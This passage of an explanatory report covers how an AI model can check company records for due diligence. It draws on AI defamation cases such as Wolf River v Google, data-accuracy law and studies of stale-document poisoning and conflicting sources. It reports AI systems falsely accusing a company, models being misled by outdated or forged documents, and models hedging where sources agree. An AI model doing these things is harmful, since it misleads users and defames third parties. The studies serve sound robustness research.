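Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, alleges a similar mix-up in a complaint it filed in March 2025, which PPC Land describes. According to the complaint, Google showed users an AI-generated claim that the state attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices, with citations to news articles, reviews and a 2022 press release from the attorney general. Wolf River says none of these sources mentioned it. The press release concerned other solar companies and lenders.

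The complaint also alleges specific losses, including a $150,000 contract that a customer cancelled after reading the claims. Wolf River has since estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) gives the evidence of lost business as one reason to consider the case stronger than earlier ones. Google has acknowledged that "mistakes can happen" with new technology and said it acted quickly to fix the problem. But PPC Land reports that a search on 11 November 2025 still produced the claim about a lawsuit.

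The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) also states that the government had never sued Wolf River, but this is press reporting, not a court's finding. In the latest reported ruling, on 9 January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge did not decide whether Google's statements were false or whether Google was at fault.

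Before linking an accusation to a company, an assistant can confirm that the cited page identifies that company. If Wolf River's account is right, this check would have caught the error in both its case and the Munich one. The check would exclude a page that never mentions the company, but it won't distinguish between two companies with the same name, so the number still matters.

### Do accuracy laws apply to AI assistants?

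Defamation claims usually follow a harmful statement, but some laws require organisations to take care over accuracy beforehand, at least for data about people. The most relevant are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the US Fair Credit Reporting Act. How far either applies to general AI assistants is disputed.

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, "having regard to the purposes" for which they use it. The UK has kept essentially the same rule. The rule protects living people but not companies, so the Munich court did not apply the GDPR to the publishers. In the worked case, the UK rule could cover a false statement about Anna Reid but not one about Harrow Vale's solvency.

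The GDPR's accuracy principle arguably applies to AI assistants because their providers process personal data when the assistants answer questions about named people, and the GDPR has no exemption for language models. A taskforce of EU data protection authorities took this view of ChatGPT in 2024. It concluded that warning users about possible errors was useful but did not satisfy the principle.

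The main counterargument doesn't help much with due diligence, because the user is asking for facts about a real person. It relies on the rule's reference to purpose. A language model produces likely text and is not a register, so perhaps the law should not hold it to a register's standard. The UK's data protection regulator has said that the accuracy required of a generative model's output depends on what people will use it for. Some also argue that a model's internal parameters do not contain personal data, but that doesn't help much either, because a search-augmented assistant reads pages that name the person before it answers.

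The Fair Credit Reporting Act is narrower, covering reports on individuals that help decide matters such as credit, insurance or employment. It requires consumer reporting agencies, such as credit bureaus and background-check firms, to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which reached the Supreme Court in 2021, arose after a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a credit report flagged him as a possible match for someone on a US sanctions list. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, and a jury found that it had not followed reasonable procedures.

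The provider of a general AI assistant can argue that it is not a consumer reporting agency, because it does not gather information to supply consumer reports. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from the owner of a research database that had wrongly linked a job applicant to a theft conviction. The company had told customers not to use the database for hiring decisions and had taken steps to enforce this.

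Disclaimers do not always work, though. In 2012 the people-search site Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without following the Act. A provider that sells an assistant for screening tenants or job applicants would therefore be in a weaker position than one whose general assistant occasionally gets a question about a director. Neither would owe Harrow Vale itself anything under the Act, because the company is not an individual.

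## Judging whether an old record still holds

Once an assistant has the right company's records, it has to decide which are still accurate. Age alone is a poor guide. A 1998 incorporation date is still correct, while last month's cash balance may already be wrong because the company has paid its staff since then.

Whether an old record still holds depends on how the fact it records can change. An incorporation date never changes. Directors, addresses and licences change when somebody makes a decision, so an entry can be correct for ten years and wrong the next day. Cash, debts and orders change constantly without any announcement.

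Whether a statement still holds also depends on its wording. "Harrow Vale had net assets of £1.2 million on 31 March 2025" will stay true indefinitely, if the accounts were right. The poor answer in the worked case dropped the date and said "Harrow Vale has net assets of £1.2 million", which was probably false within a week of that date.

A language model can learn roughly how long different facts last. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) describes an early attempt, which added "lasting" to the end of a statement and trained a small model to fill in the missing duration, from seconds to centuries.

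### A simple survival estimate

Facts that change in steps allow a rough calculation. If a fact changes for a share r of companies each year, a share 1 − r of the records still hold after one year, and the same share of those survive the next. The chance that a record still holds after t years is therefore:

(1 − r)^t

Harrow Vale's accounts are 20 months old, so t is about 1.67 years. A fact of that age has an 84% chance of still holding if it changes for 10% of companies a year, and a 31% chance if it changes for 50%.

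Those two rates are only illustrations, so an assistant should look for real ones. *Company Insolvency Statistics July 2026* (Bendle, 2026) reports that 50.3 in every 10,000 companies in England and Wales entered insolvency in the year to July 2026. At that rate, a company that was not in insolvency proceedings 20 months ago has a 99.2% chance of having stayed out of them. Even at the peak rate of the 2008–09 recession, 113.1 per 10,000, the chance would be 98.1%.

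The insolvency rate depends on which businesses are counted. The Insolvency Service's *Commentary business insolvency demography 2015 to 2025* gives 116 insolvencies per 10,000 businesses for 2025, more than twice the company rate. It counts related companies as one business, and the agency warns against comparing the two series. Part of the gap is probably due to dormant companies, which add to the number on the register but have few debts to default on. The higher rate is probably the better starting point for a manufacturer that is trading.

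Companies disappear from the register much more often than they become insolvent. Companies House's quarterly releases, most recently *Incorporated companies in the UK January to March 2026*, add up to 787,261 dissolutions in a year. *Companies register activities April 2024 to March 2025* puts the register at 5,427,787 companies at the start of that year, so the dissolution rate was about 14.5%. This is slightly too high because some of the dissolved companies will have joined the register during the year. At that rate, a company listed as "active" in a 20-month-old copy of the register has only about a 77% chance of still existing. An assistant can avoid relying on an outdated entry with almost no effort by checking the live register.

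*HALO* (2025) automates a similar calculation for databases of dated facts. It estimates a half-life for each fact from the intervals between past updates, and discards the fact once its score falls below a set threshold. By the formula above, a fact that changes for 10% of companies a year has a half-life of about 6.6 years, and one that changes for 50% has a half-life of one year.

### When the estimate misleads

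The time t runs from the date the entry was last confirmed, but it is easy to count from the original event by mistake. Suppose a company appointed a director in June 2015 and confirmed its register details in June 2026. If 10% of directors leave each year, the chance that the director is still in post in December 2026 is 95%, because t is only the half year since the confirmation. Counting from the appointment would give 30%.

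The formula also treats all companies alike. Suppose 80% of companies are stable and have a 2% chance each year of changing a certain fact, while the other 20% are in distress and have a 42% chance. The average is 10%, which again gives a record about an 84% chance of still holding after 20 months. But the chance is 97% for a stable company and 40% for a distressed one, so 84% is too low for the first and far too high for the second. An assistant that can see signs of distress, such as overdue accounts or a run of resignations, should not use the average. *HALO* has a similar weakness because it assumes whole groups of facts share one half-life.

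The formula is unnecessary when a record gives a fixed end date. A licence that runs to 31 December will very probably still be valid on 30 December, but it will not be valid on 1 January unless the regulator has renewed it.

A known event since the record was made matters most. Harrow Vale now faces a published winding-up petition, so the assistant should compare it with other companies in that position, whose prospects are far worse than those of companies in general. Based on the general insolvency rate, Harrow Vale would have about a 99% chance of having stayed out of insolvency proceedings since March 2025, but few of the companies behind that rate face a petition. The figure also doesn't measure whether Harrow Vale can pay its debts, since a company can be unable to pay for months before formal proceedings begin. The assistant should leave the 99% figure out of its answer to the buyer.

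### What outdated documents do to a model's answers

An assistant may know the right answer but give the wrong one after reading an old page. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers collected 317 reversals, or questions whose correct answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One legal reversal came in 2024, when the US Supreme Court overruled its forty-year-old doctrine that judges should defer to federal agencies. For each reversal, the researchers used dated official sources to write one document supporting the old answer and one supporting the current answer.

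An answer counted as poisoned if the model was right without any document and wrong after reading the outdated one. The poisoning rate is the share of originally right answers that turned wrong. It leaves out questions the model got wrong from the start, because the document couldn't have caused those errors.

On the medical questions, an outdated document with no instruction made 30% of answers wrong for a small Llama model and 37% for a small Qwen model. When Ahmed and colleagues added an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

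A developer might reasonably give such an instruction to stop a model from relying on old training data. With the instruction and up-to-date documents, the models answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. But the instruction also removed much of their remaining resistance to documents that no longer applied. Across four open models and all four subjects, the poisoning rate with the instruction ranged from 17% (software) to 91% (medicine).

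A model that answers correctly on its own can still be misled by an outdated document. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly without help, depending on the subject, but lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document. It lost 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these three samples are too small to give reliable rates. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may be misled less often.

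The documents in these tests contained little more than a year and a recommendation. A real web page usually has more clues to its age, so the rates may overstate the danger in ordinary use.

Asking a model to flag old material first may not help much either. In a separate test, the small Llama model labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also labelled 39 of the 87 current documents that way, so its warnings were unreliable. When the researchers told it to follow the outdated documents, it still gave wrong or unclear answers to 35 of the 53 questions it could otherwise answer.

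### Why a date is not enough

Ahmed and colleagues' most useful experiment for due diligence used 50 reversals for which official sources show exactly when the old rule stopped applying. The models were given the same old document and question twice, with the question dated once before the rule stopped applying and once after. A model that took the date into account would give the old answer for the earlier date and the current answer for the later one.

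With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B switched in only 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. With an added explicit statement of when the document stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases. Llama switched in 47 when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. The smaller versions of both models improved much less.

The researchers also copied the large models' internal representation of the question's date from the version where the document was valid into the version where it was out of date. This moved the models' preference back towards the old answer. Doing the same with the document's own date had almost no effect. So the models can use the question's date, as long as they have an end date to compare it with.

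A 2019 document doesn't show whether somebody replaced its advice in 2021, so it would be unfair to conclude that the models simply ignored the dates. Once the explicit statement supplied that fact, the model only had to compare two dates. Most of an assistant's work is therefore finding out when a record stopped applying, which will often take another search.

The study did not cover company records, and its results probably apply better to some of them than to others. A director's resignation is much like a reversal, because it happens on a particular day and the company has to report it. A balance sheet describes a company's finances on a single date and gradually becomes weaker evidence of solvency, but nobody publishes how quickly this happens.

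### Search engines and old pages

An assistant cannot rely on a search engine to filter out outdated pages. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test search engine that held both current and past versions of Wikipedia articles. When it ranked pages by relevance alone, the top five results included an outdated page for 88% of questions and a current page with the answer for 87%. Favouring newer pages cut the share of questions with an outdated page to about 50%, but it also cut the share with a current page that held the answer to 70%.

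Given a current page and two irrelevant ones, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% of questions correctly and 4% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. Adding one outdated page reduced correct answers to 81% and raised wrong answers to 15%. Putting the newest page first helped this model but made a small Qwen model much worse, so ordering pages by date is not a dependable fix. The outdated pages were earlier versions of the same articles, so they were probably harder to tell from the current pages than old pages on the open web would be.

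Many systems use a second program, called a re-ranker, to put the most useful search results first. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on 3,658 questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a football team. Each question came with one right passage and 50 wrong ones, all dated. Of the wrong passages that the re-rankers placed above the right one, 84% to 98% were outdated. That range partly reflects how many of the 50 were outdated to begin with. But the re-rankers made these mistakes even though the dates were included in their input, which fits Ahmed and colleagues' finding that a date alone has little effect.

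An instruction tuned for changing facts raised the best re-ranker's ranking score on those facts from 62 to 79 out of 100. Its score on questions with stable answers, where the researchers had attached random dates to the passages, fell only from 61 to 59. An older method that adds points for recency scored 78 on changing facts but 40 on stable ones. A system that always prefers the newest page will do badly on questions like the 1998 incorporation date, because the best source may be decades old.

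Favouring recent pages also depends on accurate dates. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that weighted relevance and recency equally, with a small bonus for wording that showed a document had replaced an earlier one. It reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were correct, but never chose the up-to-date document when they were incorrect.

### United Airlines, September 2008

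A wrong date once cost investors a lot of money. On 10 December 2002 the Chicago Tribune published a story about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company. Almost six years later, a link to it appeared among the most popular business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper with the same owner.

Cohen (2008) gives Google's account of what happened next in *Update on United Airlines story*. Google's software found the new link early on Sunday 7 September, Florida time, and followed it. The article had no date of its own, but the top of the page carried that day's date, so Google News indexed the story as new.

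Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009) reconstruct the Monday that followed in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. An employee of a financial information company found the story while searching for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to the Bloomberg service at about 10:53 a.m. United's shares were trading at $11.85. They began to plunge at about 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00, which made the company worth about $1.2 billion less than at Friday's close. The Nasdaq exchange halted trading at about 11:07, and Bloomberg carried United's denial nine minutes later.

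The shares recovered most of the loss but ended the day 11.2% down. Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the share price would have been without the false report, and the actual price did not return to that level until the seventh day. People who had sold at the bottom were worse off. Nasdaq refused to cancel the trades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*.

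Careful readers could have noticed that the old story gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares had opened that Monday at around $12. A search for later events would also have revealed the mistake, since United had left bankruptcy in 2006. An AI assistant can make the same error whenever it takes the date at the top of a page for the date of the event.

### Four steps before answering

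An assistant can guard against these errors by working through four steps for each record it plans to use.

The assistant should first find the date of the event. If the record does not give one, the assistant should look for details that indicate its age, such as a share price, a job title or a company's former name. If it finds none, it should treat the date as unknown.

Next, the assistant should find out when an update is due. Legal deadlines determine this for official filings, and many statistical releases give the date of the next one. Bendle's insolvency figures came out on 18 August 2026 with the next release set for 18 September, so newer figures should exist by the time Harrow Vale's customer asks in December. The rate had fallen only from 52.5 to 50.3 per 10,000 in a year, so the July figure is good enough for a rough estimate, but an assistant that quotes it should give its date.

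The assistant should then look for an event that supersedes the record. This needs a separate search, because a search for "Harrow Vale accounts" will mostly return accounts. To check solvency, it can search the gazette and court listings for the company's name and number. To check whether a director is still in post, it can search for news of a resignation or a successor. Finding nothing is reassuring only if the event would have left a public trace by the time of the search.

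Finally, it should write down the period for which each record holds, before it starts on the answer. For the worked case, its notes might look like this:

| Record | Event date | Next update expected | Later event found | Period to write down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with net assets of £1.2 million | 31 March 2025 | By 31 December 2026 | Winding-up petition | True of 31 March 2025 only; no guide to solvency now |
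| Register entry for Anna Reid as director | Her appointment | Within 14 days of any change | Article dating her exit to 30 October 2026 | Listed on 6 December 2026; in doubt from 30 October |
| "Active" status | Incorporation | After a winding-up order, if the court makes one | Petition, with no decision known | Company exists on 6 December 2026; check again after the hearing |
| Notice of the petition | 2 December 2026 | The hearing, normally 11 December at the earliest | None | Pending until the court decides or the creditor withdraws |

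The notes leave open whether Reid has really gone, which depends on how the assistant weighs the article against the register.

Some evidence suggests that models answer better when they first write down dated facts. In *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, Özer and Yıldız (2025) had models turn documents into short entries, each with a subject, relation, value and date, and then answer from the matching entries alone. On questions it had got wrong without documents, Llama 3 8B answered 83% correctly with this method, compared with 61% to 73% when it worked from full documents or search extracts. The larger Llama 3.1 70B gained less, reaching 81% compared with 78% for the best alternative. On questions it could already answer, the 70B model did slightly worse with the entries than with the best extracts.

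Those entries recorded when a fact was true but did not have to include when it stopped being true. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that the end date is the more valuable part, at least for large models. A careless entry is also dangerous, because a model that follows a stated end date almost perfectly will follow a wrong one too. If the assistant cannot find when a record stopped applying, it should write "end unknown" and the date on which somebody last confirmed the record.

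## What to do when sources disagree

Even after an assistant has matched its records to the right company and dated them, they may contradict one another. The assistant should work out why before choosing one, even if that one is the newest or most official. Records that seem to conflict are often both right, and when one is wrong, the best answer depends on why it is wrong.

Working in a fixed order is safer. The assistant should first check that the sources answer the same question, about the same subject, as of the same date. If they don't, it can usually report both, each with its own label. If they do, it should identify the kind of disagreement before deciding what to tell the user.

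### Kinds of disagreement

Disagreements are easiest to resolve when the sources have different dates. Suppose a data site shows that a company owes its bank £2.1 million, while the company's latest accounts show £900,000. If the data site took its figure from the previous year's accounts, the company has probably repaid part of the loan. The assistant should give the newer figure with its date, and mention the older one only if the user is likely to come across it.

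Figures can also differ because they measure different things. A manufacturer's website might advertise sales of £80 million when its accounts at Companies House show £6 million, because the website's figure is for the whole group and the accounts cover one subsidiary. A buyer who will sign a contract with the subsidiary needs the £6 million figure.

Revenue and billings are easy to confuse in the same way. Billings are what a company has invoiced, while revenue is what it has earned by delivering. If a software firm invoices £120,000 on 1 October for a year's service, its billings for that calendar year include the whole amount, but its revenue includes only three months of it:

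£120,000 × 3/12 = £30,000.

The assistant should choose the figure that fits the user's question and say what it measures. It should also choose the definition of ownership that fits the question and say which one it is using. ICAEW points out that the person on the UK register of people with significant control may not be the beneficial owner a firm identifies in its own checks, because the legal definitions differ.

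Conflicts caused by error or fraud are harder to resolve. Suppose a company's accounts show turnover of £4.2 million and its brochure claims £42 million for the same year. Somebody may have misplaced a decimal point or lied, and the assistant usually can't tell which. It should use the figure from the accounts and tell the user about the brochure, since a tenfold exaggeration would matter to anyone deciding whether to pay the company. The official record can also be false. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Essential Corporate News* (2025) lists a Companies House announcement from November 2025 about a notice to bogus directors.

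An assistant can't settle an open dispute by searching, because nobody with the authority to decide it has done so. For example, a supplier may claim that a company owes it £60,000, while the company says the parts were faulty and it owes nothing. The assistant should give both positions and say who holds them. Once a court rules, sources may still disagree because some were written before the judgment, and those may be out of date.

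### The CONFLICTS benchmark

Cattan and colleagues at Google Research built a benchmark called CONFLICTS to test whether models respond appropriately to different kinds of disagreement between sources. They took 458 queries from existing question sets and collected an average of 9.2 Google results for each. Two annotators independently decided whether the results disagreed and why, then discussed any differences in their answers. A third annotator reviewed the outcome.

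The table shows the five categories and the behaviour the researchers expected for each. The scores are for Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended thinking, first with a standard prompt and then when it was told the correct category. The researchers scored the last two categories together.

| Category | Queries | Expected answer | Standard prompt | Told the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Direct, with no added doubt | 78% | 90% |
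| Complementary information | 115 | Combines the compatible answers | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Sets out the positions neutrally | 36% | 88% |
| Outdated information | 62 | Puts current information first; may mention older figures | 74% (with misinformation) | 80% (with misinformation) |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignores the false source | See above | See above |

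When sources differ because they define a term differently, their answers mostly count as complementary information. For example, which airport is the world's biggest depends on whether "biggest" refers to land area or passenger numbers, and a good answer gives both.

Across six model set-ups, standard prompting produced the expected behaviour 59.4% to 68.3% of the time. On questions with a single correct answer, 87% to 92% of responses contained that answer but often presented it badly, for instance by treating an outdated figure as a rival view. Telling a model the correct category improved its behaviour by 24 percentage points on average.

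An assistant has to work out the category itself, and the best model in the study got it right only 65.3% of the time. The average gain fell to 9 points when the models predicted the category and then answered in a second step, and to 5.5 points when they did both in one step.

The benchmark is less informative about error and fraud. It has only five misinformation queries, probably because search engines push false pages down the rankings. In due diligence, the company under investigation writes many of the records itself and may have a reason to lie. The benchmark expects an assistant to ignore false sources, which also needs adjusting. Ignoring them is sensible when a fan site gives the wrong date for a television series, but a user would want to know that a supplier had published false figures.

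### Hedging without a conflict

Models also make the opposite error. Cattan and colleagues examined 40 of the best model's failures and found that it frequently expressed uncertainty, or offered several possible answers, when the sources did not conflict or one was merely out of date.

Having the model predict the category of conflict first raised its score on disputed topics from 36% to 73%, but lowered its score on queries with no conflict from 78% to 75%. The one-step version lowered the no-conflict score further, to 71%.

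In a company check, the accounts might show net assets of £1,204,318 while a data site rounds them to £1.2 million. An assistant that reports this as a discrepancy wastes the user's attention. If it adds a warning to every line, the user may well skip a serious one, such as a warning about a winding-up petition.

Yet models also take sides when the evidence really is divided. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B wrote short reports from contradictory passages on 100 topics. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out conflicts helped only modestly, and the models still often committed to one side. A general instruction to be cautious is therefore unlikely to fix both errors.

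### A later test of the same benchmark

How much knowing the category helps depends partly on the grader. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on 406 of the queries. Without being told a category, Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved as expected 87.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% in the original study. The new grader was more lenient, though it agreed with human annotators on 92 of 100 sampled answers.

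Giving the model the correct category added 7.4 points with this grader and 5.7 with a second one. Giving it a category predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash added 3.7 points with the first grader and nothing measurable with the second. So the correct category helps, but by less than the original 24 points suggest. A category guessed by a model may not help.

The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right category for 70.0% of queries, only a small improvement. Khatri and colleagues also took 96 queries whose sources agreed and altered one page for each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised misinformation in 52.1% of these cases and raised a false alarm on 3.1% of the unaltered versions. An assistant that reads one forged page among several accurate ones might therefore miss the forgery about half the time, or more often if the forger is more skilful than the program that wrote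 the false pages in this test.

### When the newest source is wrong

When a source may be outdated, the usual rule is to prefer the newest one. This works if the fact could have changed between the dates of the two sources and the newer source was in a position to know.

A blog post from December might give a company's revenue for the year to March as £9 million, while the audited accounts from October give £7.4 million. The year was over before either source appeared, so the later figure cannot reflect a change in the business. It is either a correction or a mistake, and probably a mistake unless the company has restated its accounts. Trusting the newest source can also fail because of fraud, since someone who files a false change of director creates the newest record on the register.

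The rule is also unclear about which date counts. In the worked case, the assistant reads the register on 6 December, more than two weeks after the trade article appeared, so the register is newer by retrieval date. But the entry for Anna Reid dates from her appointment, while the article describes an event on 30 October, so the article is newer by event date. Event dates are the better choice, because reading an old entry later adds nothing unless somebody has confirmed the entry in the meantime.

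*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), which uses the CONFLICTS categories, words the rule more carefully, telling the model to prioritise "the most recent and credible information". This wording excludes an anonymous blog, but it doesn't help when the most recent source isn't the most credible.

Models may be better at choosing the more recent source than the more reliable one. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open models a written summary and a series of numbers that supported opposite conclusions. In one test, the source covering the more recent period was always right, and the models mostly followed it. In another, the researchers marked one source as incomplete or corrupted, or removed half its numbers, and most models did worse at choosing the intact one. They also tended to favour whichever source came last in the prompt.

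Carletti and colleagues used synthetic data and models of at most 14 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to current assistants. They also never set a newer source against a more reliable one, which is the test needed for due diligence. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which a researcher would pair each question with a genuine update and a plausible false one, then measure how often the model changes its answer when it should and when it shouldn't. This would distinguish a model that judges sources well from one that accepts whatever information it was given last.

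Models seem to make little use of publication dates. When Khatri and colleagues removed every date from the search results, or added a recency ranking, none of the 11 specialised classifiers they tested became significantly better or worse at naming the category. The classifiers apparently relied on wording such as "former" or "as of". A register entry that just lists Reid as a director has no such wording, so an assistant may not notice when it is outdated.

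### ConflictRAG

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects, classifies and resolves conflicts between documents. For each question, it retrieves five documents and compares all ten pairs. A small classifier handles 73% of the pairs and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. The system labels each conflict as temporal, factual or a matter of opinion. For temporal conflicts, it ranks the documents by date, and for conflicts of opinion, it presents all sides.

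For factual conflicts, a language model scores each document from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. The system then gives each criterion j a weight:

wⱼ = (1 − Eⱼ) / Σₖ(1 − Eₖ)

Eⱼ measures how evenly the documents score on criterion j, and it equals 1 when they all score the same. Such a criterion gets no weight because it can't help distinguish between the documents. The system then favours the document whose weighted scores are closest to the best available on every criterion.

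Authority received the largest average weight (0.312), ahead of recency (0.245), because the documents differed more in authority. This doesn't show that authority is the better guide to truth. A more useful check compared the method with human judges on 200 factual conflicts. The method chose the same source as the judges 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly and 71.2% when all criteria counted equally.

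With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, the full system answered 68.9% of questions correctly on one benchmark of conflicting evidence, compared with 49.2% for ordinary retrieval and 63.1% for a prompt that asked the model to find and classify conflicts in one step. Removing the system's notes about conflicts lowered the grader's scores by 2.2 to 2.5 points, so some of the gain over that prompt came from presentation. On a test set with artificial conflicts, treating every conflict as factual cut correct answers from 71.4% to 63.5%, which supports identifying the kind of conflict before choosing how to respond.

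The label can also determine the answer. If the system classed the disagreement over Reid as temporal, it would rank the sources by date and probably follow the article. If it classed the disagreement as factual, it would give weight to the register's authority. The classifier chose the right type for 74.3% of pairs on the artificial test set and 65.7% on naturally ambiguous questions, so an assistant should not rely on the label alone to settle a matter like this.

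### How auditors handle inconsistent evidence

Auditors face the same problem, with better access to the evidence. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025) requires an auditor who gets inconsistent evidence from two sources to decide what changes or additions to the audit will resolve the matter, and to consider whether it affects other parts of the audit. The US rule for audits of listed companies, paragraph 29 of the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, is much the same.

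Both standards require the auditor to do more work rather than simply believe the newer or more official source. For an assistant, that means searching again or telling the user which document to request. The assistant should also consider whether the conflict casts doubt on the company's other claims, because a company that has exaggerated its turnover may also have exaggerated its order book.

The PCAOB's general guidance is that evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it alone, and that an original document is more reliable than a copy. A public body runs the register, but the entry for Reid rests on what Harrow Vale has reported, so the guidance gives the register less support than its public status suggests. The trade article may come from someone outside the company, but it is indirect evidence unless the journalist saw a document.

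Asking the company is useful but not enough. According to the FRC, inquiry alone does not ordinarily provide sufficient evidence that there is no material misstatement, and management's refusal to confirm something can be evidence too. The FRC also says auditors must document information that is inconsistent with their final conclusion on a significant matter. The poor answer in the worked case failed to do this when it left out the article and the petition.

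### The UK duty to report ownership discrepancies

UK law sets out what to do when the company register and other evidence disagree about who owns a company. Regulation 30A of the money laundering regulations, *Requirement to report discrepancies in registers*, applies to businesses such as banks, accountants and solicitors. Before taking on a company as a client, they must obtain its ownership details from the register. If these differ materially from what the business learns in its own checks, it must tell the registrar, who must investigate and, if necessary, resolve the difference. Since April 2023, the duty to report has continued throughout the client relationship (UK government, *Changes to reporting material discrepancies to Companies House*, 2023).

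*The Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2022* defines which differences are material. A difference such as a missing owner, a different name or a wrong date of birth is material only if someone could reasonably link it to money laundering or terrorist financing, or think that it conceals details of the client's business. A harmless misspelling would not normally qualify. An assistant could avoid needless hedging by similarly asking whether a difference could affect the user's decision.

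The duty in regulation 30A is still in force. *The Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) changed the regulation only to let banks check the register later when they take on a failed bank's customers. A related rule stops businesses from relying on the company register alone to verify ownership. According to the SRA's *Changes to Money Laundering Regulations* (2025), this rule has also clearly applied to the register of overseas entities since November 2025.

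The procedure gives an assistant limited direct help because the law keeps the reports out of public view. An ownership entry that a bank has challenged can look the same as one that nobody has questioned. Some businesses also fail to report, as ICAEW found when it reviewed accountancy firms. The duty to report does not cover a buyer paying a deposit, or a disagreement about a director who is not also an owner.

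### Resolving the worked case

Harrow Vale's "active" status on the company register does not conflict with the winding-up petition, because the register does not show petitions. The assistant should report both facts.

The accounts and the petition are also compatible, since they differ in date and subject. Because Harrow Vale may dispute the debt, the assistant should write that a creditor has petitioned to wind up the company, not that the company has failed to pay its debts.

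If the article is about Reid leaving the board, it conflicts with the register, which still lists her as a director. The 14-day reporting deadline passed on 13 November, so the time allowed for reporting cannot explain the conflict. Either Reid is still a director, and the article is wrong or is about her leaving a job, or Harrow Vale has missed the deadline.

Harrow Vale could plausibly have missed the deadline, because a company in financial trouble may neglect its paperwork. Before concluding that the article is right, the assistant should reread it to see whether it mentions the board and where the journalist got the date, and check what else the company has filed since 30 October. If the company reported a new director in November but nothing about Reid, she is somewhat more likely to have stayed.

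The best evidence would be Reid's signed resignation letter or, if the shareholders removed her, their resolution, because either would record the event itself. A notice on the public register that her appointment had ended would normally be enough for a buyer, though it would still be the company's own account. The law abolished companies' own registers of directors from 18 November 2025, according to Foot Anstey's *Corporate governance key updates* (2025), so the buyer can no longer count on having one to compare with the public register.

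Without one of these documents, the assistant should leave the question open. It can tell the buyer that the register listed Reid as a director on 6 December, that a trade article dates her departure to 30 October, and that the company is more than three weeks late in reporting the change if she left the board that day.

No single public document would settle the solvency question in the same way. A winding-up order would be very strong evidence that Harrow Vale could not pay its debts, but a dismissal might only mean the company had paid this creditor. The buyer would need current information from the company, such as recent management accounts and bank statements, and would have to treat that information with some caution because the company wants the deposit.

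## Telling independent sources from copies

In the worked case, four pages list Anna Reid as a director and one article reports her departure, but three of the four pages are data sites that copied the register. Those sites would list her for as long as the register did, even if she had left. Counting pages therefore mostly measures how often sites republished a claim.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives an example close to due diligence, in which three analysts predict that a firm will default. Their agreement is strong evidence if one has read the firm's audited accounts, another has seen its bank payments and the third has interviewed its suppliers. It is much weaker evidence if all three worked from the same credit-rating report, however different their arguments sound.

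### What a copy is worth

Suppose a source is four times likelier to report a claim when it is true than when it is false. If the odds start even, one report moves them to 4 to 1, or 80%. Each further report multiplies the odds by four again, provided that its author found out separately. Four independent reports therefore give:

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 to 1, or 99.6%.

Now suppose three of the four are copies. Once the original exists, a copy is just as likely to appear if the original is wrong as if it is right, so it multiplies the odds by one:

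4 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 4 to 1, or 80%.

Someone who counts pages would put the risk of error at 1 in 257, when it is 1 in 5.

In the Harrow Vale case, if the register and the trade article are equally reliable, each shifting the odds by a factor of four, they cancel out because they point in opposite directions. The odds that Reid is still a director stay even. An assistant that also counted each of the three data sites as an independent source would get odds of 64 to 1, or 98.5%, even though the sites add no new information about Reid. The factor of four is illustrative, and the register's real factor may well be lower.

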